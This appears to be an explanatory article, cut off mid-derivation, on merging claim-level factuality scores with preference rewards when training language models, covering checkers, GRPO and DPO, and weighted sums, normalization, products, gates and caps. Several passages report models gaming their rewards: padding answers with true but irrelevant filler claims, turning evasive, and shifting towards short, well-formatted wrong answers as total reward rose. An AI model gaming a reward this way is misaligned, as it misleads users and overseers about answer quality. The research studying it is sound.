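# Combining factuality penalties with preference rewards when training models to write long answers

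## The two signals and why developers merge them

Long answers from large language models contain statements that anyone can check, such as dates, names and figures. Models sometimes get these wrong while sounding sure of them, a fault called hallucination. The quality of an answer also depends on whether it addresses the question, includes the important points and reads clearly, which nobody can look up. Developers want to improve both accuracy and these other qualities, but training needs a single signal that marks some answers as better than others.

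A common approach combines two scores. The factuality score comes from checking the answer's statements against evidence. The preference reward rates the answer as a whole, and comes from either a model fitted to people's choices between answers or a language model acting as judge. The merging rule is the formula or procedure that turns the two scores into one training signal.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

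Take a five-sentence biography with one wrong date:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. With her husband Pierre she discovered polonium and radium. In 1905 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. She died in France in 1934.

To find factual mistakes in an answer, an automatic checker first has a language model split the text into short claims that can be checked one at a time. The model replaces pronouns with names, so "she shared the physics prize in 1903" becomes "Marie Curie shared the physics prize in 1903". The checker then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a language model uses that evidence to label the claim supported or unsupported.

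One reasonable split gives ten claims: Curie was a physicist, she was a chemist, she was born in Warsaw, she moved to Paris in 1891, she studied at the Sorbonne, she and Pierre discovered polonium, they discovered radium, she shared the physics prize in 1905, she died in France, and she died in 1934. The total number of claims, T, is 10. If the search works, every claim passes except the one about the prize, so the number of supported claims, S, is 9. Factual precision is P = S/T = 0.9, and the hallucination rate, here meaning the share of unsupported claims, is 0.1. Researchers also use S by itself to measure an answer's detail level.

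Precision favours brevity. The single sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist" would score a perfect 1.0. A measure called F1@K corrects for this by setting a target of K supported claims and combining precision with a form of recall:

$$R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) sets K at 20 for biographies. With that target, the Curie answer has a recall of 0.45 and an F1@20 of 0.60, while the one-claim answer has an F1@20 of only about 0.10. Raising K to 64 lowers the same Curie answer's F1 score to 0.24, so scores with different targets are not comparable. This recall is also a limited measure, because it counts any supported claim and does not use a list of what a biography of Curie should contain.

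Three checkers recur in this research. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built the oldest, *FActScore*, to check the facts in biographies against Wikipedia. It checks individual facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. FActScore measures only precision and excludes prompts that the model declined to answer.

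SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on other subjects. It reports F1@K, with K based on the lengths that people prefer. Precision and F1@K can differ widely. In *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had the highest precision of the models compared, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

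VeriScore also searches Google, but extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticized FActScore and SAFE for breaking down everything, including opinions and trivia. SAFE, for example, had extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". Human raters preferred SAFE's lists of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons. VeriScore keeps an event together with its place and time, so Curie's death in France in 1934 would be one claim instead of two. That change alone would lower the sample's precision from 9/10 to 8/9. For K, VeriScore uses the median number of claims that models produce in the domain.

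A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results for Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted, and the results were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Amatya and colleagues later audited 300 claims. Among those on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but 65% of those it rejected. Training on these labels will therefore sometimes penalize a model for stating a true but obscure fact.

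Checking answers used to be slow, too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, needed about two minutes per answer with the original VeriScore code. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it practical to check answers during training.

### Scoring the answer as a whole

Preference rewards begin with comparisons. People, or a language model standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, so that the numbers account for the choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, here in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use:

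$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt x, and r is the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred; if one answer's reward is one point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices the same. A preference reward therefore has no natural zero, whereas precision runs from 0 to 1. Neither scale determines how many points of preference reward to subtract for a wrong date, so the merging rule has to set that number.

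Developers can also prompt a language model to act as a judge, grading one answer or choosing between two, without first fitting it to preference data. The win rate, a common measure of helpfulness, is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses the trained model's answer over a comparison model's.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 of these scorers on long answers in question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In every category except reasoning, which used pairs, the scorer had to rank one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. A small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, had the best overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, used as judges, came within half a point overall but scored only 58.0% and 57.1% on question answering,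 compared with Skywork's 87.5%.

Judges did much worse when they had to grade each answer separately instead of picking the best of four. GPT-4.1's score fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, largely because judges often gave several answers the same grade, which the benchmark counts as a failure. This matters for training methods that need a score for every answer. Outside the reasoning category, the benchmark's "good" answers are those that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated higher, so it partly measures agreement with those two models. All the scorers date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

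### From scores to training

Most of the training methods in this field include a brake. Rafailov and colleagues write the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on a preference reward, as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers. The model changes little when β is high, and lowering β gives it more freedom to increase the reward, including by exploiting the reward's mistakes.

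Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward. The method then computes an advantage for every answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four biographies of Curie earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the two better ones more likely and the two worse ones less likely. Any part of the reward that is the same for the whole group cancels out, so if a judge likes all four biographies equally, only factuality affects that training step. Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches small gaps, so rewards of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 would yield the same advantages. Chen and colleagues use a variant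 without this division.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling of new answers during training. It takes pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ and minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

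where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. No reward appears in the formula, only the order of the pair. A developer who wants DPO to take account of factuality must therefore change which answer counts as chosen, or change the loss.

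### Why one signal is not enough

A judge or reward model can rate a fluent false answer above a correct one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false answer, with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Across nearly 40 reward models, even leading ones averaged only 46.6% accuracy when the false answer had the more attractive style, below the 50% expected from guessing.

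That was 2024, and reward models have changed since, but the difficulty has more than one source. A judge without reference material may lack information about the year of Curie's prize. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that such a judge may then fail to tell a correct answer from a plausible fabrication. The human choices behind many reward models have the same weakness. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), preference scores underweight factual errors, and raters favour assertive answers. Formatting can also mislead judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five language models favoured answers with headings and similar markup more strongly than human readers did, though on only 30 pairs.

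Even a judge given the correct answer grades errors rather coarsely. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 correct answers and corrupted each to four increasing degrees. The mildest corruption in their example moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, an error similar to the one about Curie's prize. They then measured the correlation between each score and the severity of the errors, where −1 would be perfect. Six open models acting as judges scored between −0.62 and −0.74, while checkers that split the answer into claims scored between −0.82 and −0.87. The judges were small by current standards.

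Length adds to the problem. Huang and colleagues planted false statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put matching true statements in a second copy. GPT-4o picked the true copy less reliably as answers grew longer, and did worst with errors in the middle. The Skywork classifier they tested was less affected by length but caught errors mainly near the end. Real errors may be even harder to catch, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that models make naturally than with mistakes they make on instruction. These weaknesses may help explain why preference training can make models less factual, a result that Amatya and colleagues cite from earlier work on RLHF.

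Precision alone fails in the opposite way. Chen and colleagues imagine a useless model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Its precision is perfect because every claim is true, and a long article also contains enough supported claims for a perfect F1@K. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues call such true but unhelpful statements filler claims.

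Checkers also miss omissions, because they score only what the model wrote. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that recounts her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she regained her place and became queen. To measure such gaps, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a checklist of points for each question and rewards rubric coverage, the share of those points that the answer includes. Without some incentive for completeness, models can learn to avoid hallucinations by including less information in their answers, as they did in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

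One signal also cannot replace the other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's relevance to the question and its correctness. Legal questions may be an extreme case, but with a correlation that low, selecting for relevance barely improves accuracy.

### The merging rules

The simplest merging rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, as Chen and colleagues do with precision, detail level and a judge's verdict. Other rules let one score limit another, by multiplying the scores (a product), counting one score only if another passes a test (a gate), or limiting the total reward while an answer contains an error (a cap). *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards only answers in which a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and relies on the KL penalty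 to preserve the starting model's other qualities. Sentence-level rewards score each sentence separately, so the wrong prize date counts against its own sentence and not the four around it. For DPO, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses factuality labels to swap the chosen and rejected answers in preference pairs where the chosen answer is less factual.

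## Adding the scores in a weighted sum

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues, a group at Meta, published a weighted sum for training a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. An answer y with S supported claims out of T earns

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\,\log(1+S)+\mu\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

An answer that breaks the required format, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the final answer in another, gets −1 instead.

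The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. The 1 is there to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also stops very short answers from scoring well. An answer whose claims are all true scores 0.5 with one claim, 0.83 with five and 0.95 with twenty, whereas plain precision would be 1.0 each time.

The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the last. Going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about 0.07 to the reward if λ is 0.1, and 0.007 if λ is 0.01.

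The third term is the preference reward, which uses the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge writes a reference answer to the question, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and then compares the trained model's answer with it. If the judge prefers the trained model's answer, the term adds μ, regardless of the margin; otherwise it adds nothing. Chen and colleagues instructed the judge not to verify facts or let length influence the verdict, so only the claim checker checks accuracy. They wanted the term to show whether training was making answers worse than the starting model's. Using that model as the judge also meant they didn't have to run another one to write the reference answers. They did not try a stronger judge.

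The faster version of VeriScore supplies S and T. Its speed depended on running eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B for extraction and verification on 32 H100 GPUs, the same number the training workers used.

### What a false claim costs

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between its terms. Chen and colleagues' main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the judge's vote is worth as much as 0.1 on the precision term. Suppose one version of an answer has S true claims and no false ones, and another version adds k false claims that make it more appealing. If the checker labels everything correctly, the precision term falls by

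$$\frac{S}{S+1}-\frac{S}{S+1+k}$$

With twenty true claims, the term starts at 20/21 = 0.952. Two false claims lower it to 20/23 = 0.870, a loss of 0.083, and three lower it to 20/24 = 0.833, a loss of 0.119. If the judge prefers the answer with the extra claims, an answer with two errors scores higher than the error-free one, but an answer with three scores lower. With five true claims, a single error lowers the term from 0.833 to 0.714, a bigger loss than the judge's vote can offset. With forty, the vote can offset four errors. In very long answers, it can offset about one false claim for every nine true ones.

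Because the reward depends on the share of claims that are wrong, each error lowers it less as the answer gets longer. But a reader who relies on a wrong date is misled just as much, however many other claims are correct.

The Curie biography shows another weakness. With nine supported claims out of ten, its precision term is 9/11, or 0.818. Correcting the date of the prize would raise the term to 0.909, deleting the claim about the prize would raise it to 0.900, and keeping the mistake but adding ten true claims would raise it to 0.905. The three changes raise the term by nearly the same amount, although only the first gives the reader the correct date. The judge might score the deletion or the padding lower, but it does not check facts, so it has no basis for scoring the right date above the wrong one.

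These weights affect training only when the model's answers to the same prompt differ in the qualities being scored. In this setup, GRPO compares four answers per prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. If one of the four wins the judge's vote, its advantage rises by 0.075 and the advantage of each of the others falls by 0.025.

### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions, modelled on real chatbot conversations and on known fact-seeking prompts. For 3,000 of them, the starting model wrote ten answers each, and the most precise answer became an example for ordinary fine-tuning. The other 4,000 questions served for GRPO. The tests covered six sets of prompts: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hard portions of Factory and FactBench. The original VeriScore code counted the claims, and GPT-4o chose between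 each trained model's answers and the starting model's. The averages were:

| Reward in GRPO | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
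| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone produced nearly all of the factual improvement, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers below the originals. Adding the judge's score raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The higher win rate is worth that loss, especially since the judge was a small model and a much stronger one did the final grading.

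Without the judge, the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate was only 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The Leon Wildes answer, which drifted from the man to immigration law, is a more obvious example of the same fault. The formula shows why a judge may fail to prevent it. Twenty true claims about immigration law score 0.95 on the precision term alone. A relevant answer with three true claims scores 0.75, and the judge's vote, weighted at μ = 0.1, raises it only to 0.85. At that weight, an error-free answer about Wildes that wins the judge's vote still needs at least six claims to score higher than the twenty irrelevant ones.

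The main model, with λ = 0, leaves out the detail term. Its 23% gain in supported claims therefore came without any explicit reward for detail, though the 1 in the denominator may have helped. Chen and colleagues also consider λ = 0.01 a reasonable choice for developers who want fuller answers and can accept some loosely related material. A λ of 0.1 is harder to defend. Precision was barely a point lower than the main model's, but the average answer contained 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8. The much longer answers diluted the extra unsupported claims, so precision hardly changed.

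The ablation also helps compare GRPO with DPO. Chen and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with DPO, on pairs of similar length that differed in precision. It reached 67.8% precision, almost matching the main model, but its win rate was 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the win-rate gap between DPO and the main model seems to come from the judge term, and the rest from the training method or other differences.

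The main model's win rate was 65.2% on LongFact but 47.1% on Factory's hard prompts, where precision rose the most, from 22.2% to 54.8%. A sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York suggests what the gains look like. The starting model gave a founder's name, an annual number of emergency visits and a list of notable people that included the philosopher Quine as a staff psychiatrist. The trained model left all of these out and added the street address. It also added remarks that are easy to verify but not very informative, such as that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties.

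No people checked the claims or judged the answers in this study. Training and testing both used VeriScore, although with different models inside it, so some of the improvement could come from the trained model learning to write in ways that score well on VeriScore.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

In Chen and colleagues' reward, precision and the judge's verdict both run from 0 to 1, so it is easy to work out how much a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. Many reward models give scores with no fixed range, which can make the stated weights misleading. GRPO responds to differences within a group of answers, so for any given weight, a score that varies more within the group has more influence.

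Suppose four answers have precisions of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and a reward model scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4. Adding the two scores with equal weights gives 1.95, 3.90, 2.85 and 4.80. This ranks the answers exactly as the reward model does, with the least accurate one first. One remedy is to subtract each score's group mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding. The precisions become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the reward model's scores become −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34, and the totals are 0, 0.89, −0.89 and 0. The second answer now ranks first because it is above average on both scores.

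Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) similarly normalized scores in *LongWriter-Zero* when training a model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They used rewards for length, writing quality and format. They scaled each reward to between −1 and 1 within its group and averaged the resulting advantages, so that length or format could not overwhelm the writing score. They list as a limitation that the writing reward model did not assess detailed factual accuracy.

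Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, turned the idea into a general modification of GRPO. The NVIDIA-led team standardizes each reward separately within the group and then takes the weighted sum:

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the k-th reward for answer j. Normalizing again across the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

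Besides handling differences in scale, normalizing each reward separately preserves differences that normalizing the total can remove. For example, suppose two groups each contain two answers, scored with two pass-or-fail rewards. The first answer fails both tests in each group, while the second passes one test in the first group and both in the second. Ordinary GRPO gives the second answer an advantage of about 0.71 in either group, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total. With separate normalization the advantages are about 0.71 and 1.41, so passing both tests counts for more.

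*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts separate normalization and describes a further problem with normalizing the sum. When one reward rises as another falls, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. Factuality and preference could easily behave this way, for instance when the more confident answers are preferred but less accurate. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also normalizes rewards separately, with weights, to train a model that answers questions by searching.

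Chen and colleagues use a simpler approach, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-use task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model learned to choose tools about as well as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the output format. 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for separate normalization. The format signal may have been too weak, since the format reward ran only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. Chen and colleagues were less likely to have this problem because they first taught the format by fine-tuning, and their −1 for malformed answers is large compared with the other terms.

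Normalizing the scores separately also has drawbacks for factuality. It magnifies small differences in precision, and much of such a difference may be noise if the checker often rejects true but obscure claims. It also makes the penalty for an error vary from group to group. In Chen and colleagues' reward with μ = 0.1, a judge's vote always counts as much as 0.1 of precision, but after normalization the equivalent amount of precision depends on how much the answers in the group differ. Liu and colleagues tested tool use, mathematics and code, where checking is more reliable than for long answers.

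Their mathematics experiment also shows the limits of weights in general. The model earned one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which was much easier. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked more predictably, but that makes one reward depend on the other, so the total is no longer a plain sum.

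### Adding a general preference model to factual rewards

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combined more signals. Their method, KLCF, came out of Baidu in September 2025, and it avoids web searches during training by preparing the factual material beforehand. For each question, the starting model writes eight answers. A checker compares their claims with Wikipedia, and the supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about ten points. The reward is then

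$$R=\kappa R_{\mathrm{recall}}+\gamma R_{\mathrm{precision}}+\mu R_{\mathrm{truth}}+0.1\,R_g+R_l+R_f$$

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. $R_{\mathrm{recall}}$ is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. $R_{\mathrm{precision}}$ looks only at checklist points that the answer addresses, and gives the share it gets right. $R_{\mathrm{truth}}$ covers every claim, including those outside the checklist: a model trained on the verified claims estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the estimates are averaged over the answer. At the 14-billion-parameter size, this model classified about 83% of test claims correctly. $R_l$ and $R_f$ are penalties for excessive length and for bad formatting.

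The preference reward, $R_g$, comes from a small Skywork reward model. Li and colleagues needed it because they trained directly from a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A KL penalty would have kept the model close to that behavior. When they applied KLCF to an instruction-tuned model, they dropped $R_g$ and used a KL penalty instead.

A score with a small weight can affect training more than a heavily weighted score that is already near its maximum. The Skywork preference score had a weight of only 0.1, but it rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 over training, which added 0.07 to the total reward. The truthfulness score had five times the weight but rose only from 0.85 to 0.95, which added 0.05.

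Li and colleagues then varied the three factual weights. The table gives recall and precision on LongWiki, a test built from Wikipedia topics, and the win rate against the starting model on LongFact. Recall counts supported claims up to a target of 32.

| κ (recall) | γ (checklist precision) | μ (truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
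| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

When truthfulness was the only factual reward, the model became precise but evasive and lost most comparisons, even though the formula still included a preference reward. Giving recall a weight of one quarter made a very large difference. Li and colleagues chose the second mixture, which improved precision over the starting model without losing coverage. Much of the advantage behind the win rates near 95% may come from the model having learned to write a proper answer at all, since the opponent was a base model prompted with ten examples.

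One of Li and colleagues' baselines seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding the number of supported claims lowered the win rate. Starting from a fine-tuned model, GRPO with FActScore as its factual reward had a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact, and adding a reward for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%. The judges had different instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so extra claims help even if they stray somewhat from the question. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o how well the answers followed instructions.

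KLCF's preparation took about 20 hours. After that, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore in the same setup. But the checklist contains only facts that appeared in the starting model's eight answers, so the recall term doesn't reward any other fact, however important it is.

### Weights that change during training

A fixed sum can go wrong even when every reward in it is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted towards short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned almost two points out of three. Once these filled the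 groups of sampled answers, GRPO had few correct ones to reinforce.

Their remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. A reward gains weight if its average lags behind the others, if it fluctuates, or if it has stopped improving. They also tested this on long answers with citations, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, fixed weights raised the citation score from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered correctness from 22.2 to 18.0. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need fuller answers, correctness was 58.8 with fixed weights and 63.9 with adaptive ones. In claim checking, if precision stays low because the checker keeps rejecting true but obscure claims, the method would give that noisy score more weight.

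A developer can also set a target and let training find the weight that meets it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did this for rewards that stop being useful beyond a certain level. They noted that the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts, because pushing a reward past that level makes the text worse. One of their versions keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach a threshold. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which rise while a reward is below its threshold and fall once it is above. For factuality, a developer could set a target of 90% precision without guessing how many judge votes should offset an error. The original experiment was small. It trained GPT-2 to write lines of everyday dialogue, with rewards for resembling a reference reply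 in wording and intent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented the approach with a reward model built on a language model. Neither experiment included a factuality score. A precision target would also let longer answers dilute errors, as the weighted sum does, because 90% precision allows one error in an answer with ten claims and five in an answer with fifty.

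## Letting one score limit another through products, gates and caps

In a weighted sum, a high enough preference score can offset the penalty for a false claim. Other ways of combining scores let one score limit how much another contributes, so good style counts for less, or for nothing, when an answer contains errors.

### What an error costs under each rule

Let P be an answer's factual precision and q its preference score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four rules then differ from the weighted sum:

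- A product multiplies the two scores, so R = P·q.
- A hard gate counts the preference score only if there is no error. R = q when P = 1, and R = 0 otherwise.
- A cap limits the total while an error remains. R = q when P = 1, and otherwise R is q or the cap c, whichever is lower.
- A conditional penalty charges for errors at a rate that depends on another score. With q as that score, R = q − λ(q)·(1 − P).

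The table shows how much these rules differ for the ten-claim biography of Marie Curie. It gives the reward for correcting one wrong claim, assuming the correction leaves q unchanged. The cap is 0.5, and the conditional penalty has a weight of 1 when q is at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Fixing the only error, q = 0.4 | Fixing the only error, q = 0.8 | Fixing one of two errors, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
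| Weighted sum, P + q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hard gate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional penalty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The hard gate gives by far the largest reward for removing the last error and nothing for removing any other, so it suits long answers poorly. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with forty claims is free of errors only 13% of the time. In more than half of groups of four such answers, none would pass, so all four would get zero reward and GRPO would get no training signal from them. A cap is less strict, because flawed answers that score below it still get different rewards, though the differences reflect only their quality.

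Like the weighted sum, these formulas do not separate correcting the date of Curie's prize from deleting it.

### Products and their exchange rate

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum:

$$\log R=\log P+\log q$$

A product therefore ranks answers by the sum of their log scores, so only proportional changes matter. If precision falls from 1.0 to 0.9, q has to rise by a ninth to compensate, from 0.4 to 0.44 or from 0.8 to 0.89. If precision falls from 0.3 to 0.2, q has to rise by half. For any given q, offsetting a loss of 0.1 takes a larger rise when precision is already low, whereas in a weighted sum it always takes the same rise.

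Multiplying a product by a constant weight has little effect, because it scales every reward equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. To give factuality more influence, a developer can raise the factuality score P to a power greater than 1. With P²·q, one error in ten claims lowers the reward by 19%, compared with 10% under P·q.

Products also need scores with a meaningful zero, which the raw output of a reward model lacks. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1.0 and a raw preference score of 1.0, and another has a precision of 0.8 and a raw score of 1.5. The products are 1.0 and 1.2, so the less accurate answer wins. Adding five points to both raw scores leaves the predicted human choices unchanged, but the products become 6.0 and 5.2, so the more accurate answer wins. When the raw score is negative, lower precision even raises the reward. With a raw score of −1, an error that lowers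 precision from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the reward from −1 to −0.9.

Wang and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). For each reward, they subtract a reference answer's score from the raw score and pass the difference through the logistic function. They then add up the logarithms of the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each logistic output is the probability that the answer beats the reference on one quality. If those comparisons are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality.

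### Soft and hard gates

Switching between rewards predates factuality training. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

A switch like this and a product can amount to the same thing. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, showed this for a penalty on long answers. They multiply the task reward R by a factor S that shrinks with length:

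$$S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When R can only be 0 or 1, this product gives the same reward as a gate that adds the penalty S − 1 only to correct answers. A wrong answer gets 0 under both rules, and a correct answer gets S, since 1 × S = 1 + (S − 1). The same algebra applies to factuality. If the judge only passes or fails an answer, P·q is a gate that rewards precision only in answers that pass. If the factual check is pass-or-fail instead, the product is the hard gate defined above.

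Gates and products behave differently when rewards are continuous. Li, Lou and colleagues trained chat models on a reward model's scores and tried gates that applied the length penalty only to answers that scored above a threshold. At every threshold they tested, the task reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO, and answers became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute this to the jump at the threshold, where a tiny gain in quality triggers the penalty. The product matched ordinary GRPO's reward while keeping length under control. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 90.6 with answers twice as long.

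They also derive how a product behaves inside GRPO. Written for precision and preference, with μ for a group average, the reward's distance from its average is

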